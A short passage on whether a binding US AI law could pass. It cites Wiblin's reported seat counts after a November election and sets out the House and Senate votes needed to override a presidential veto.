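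A binding American law is possible but not close. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and that some Republican senators also want action on AI. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
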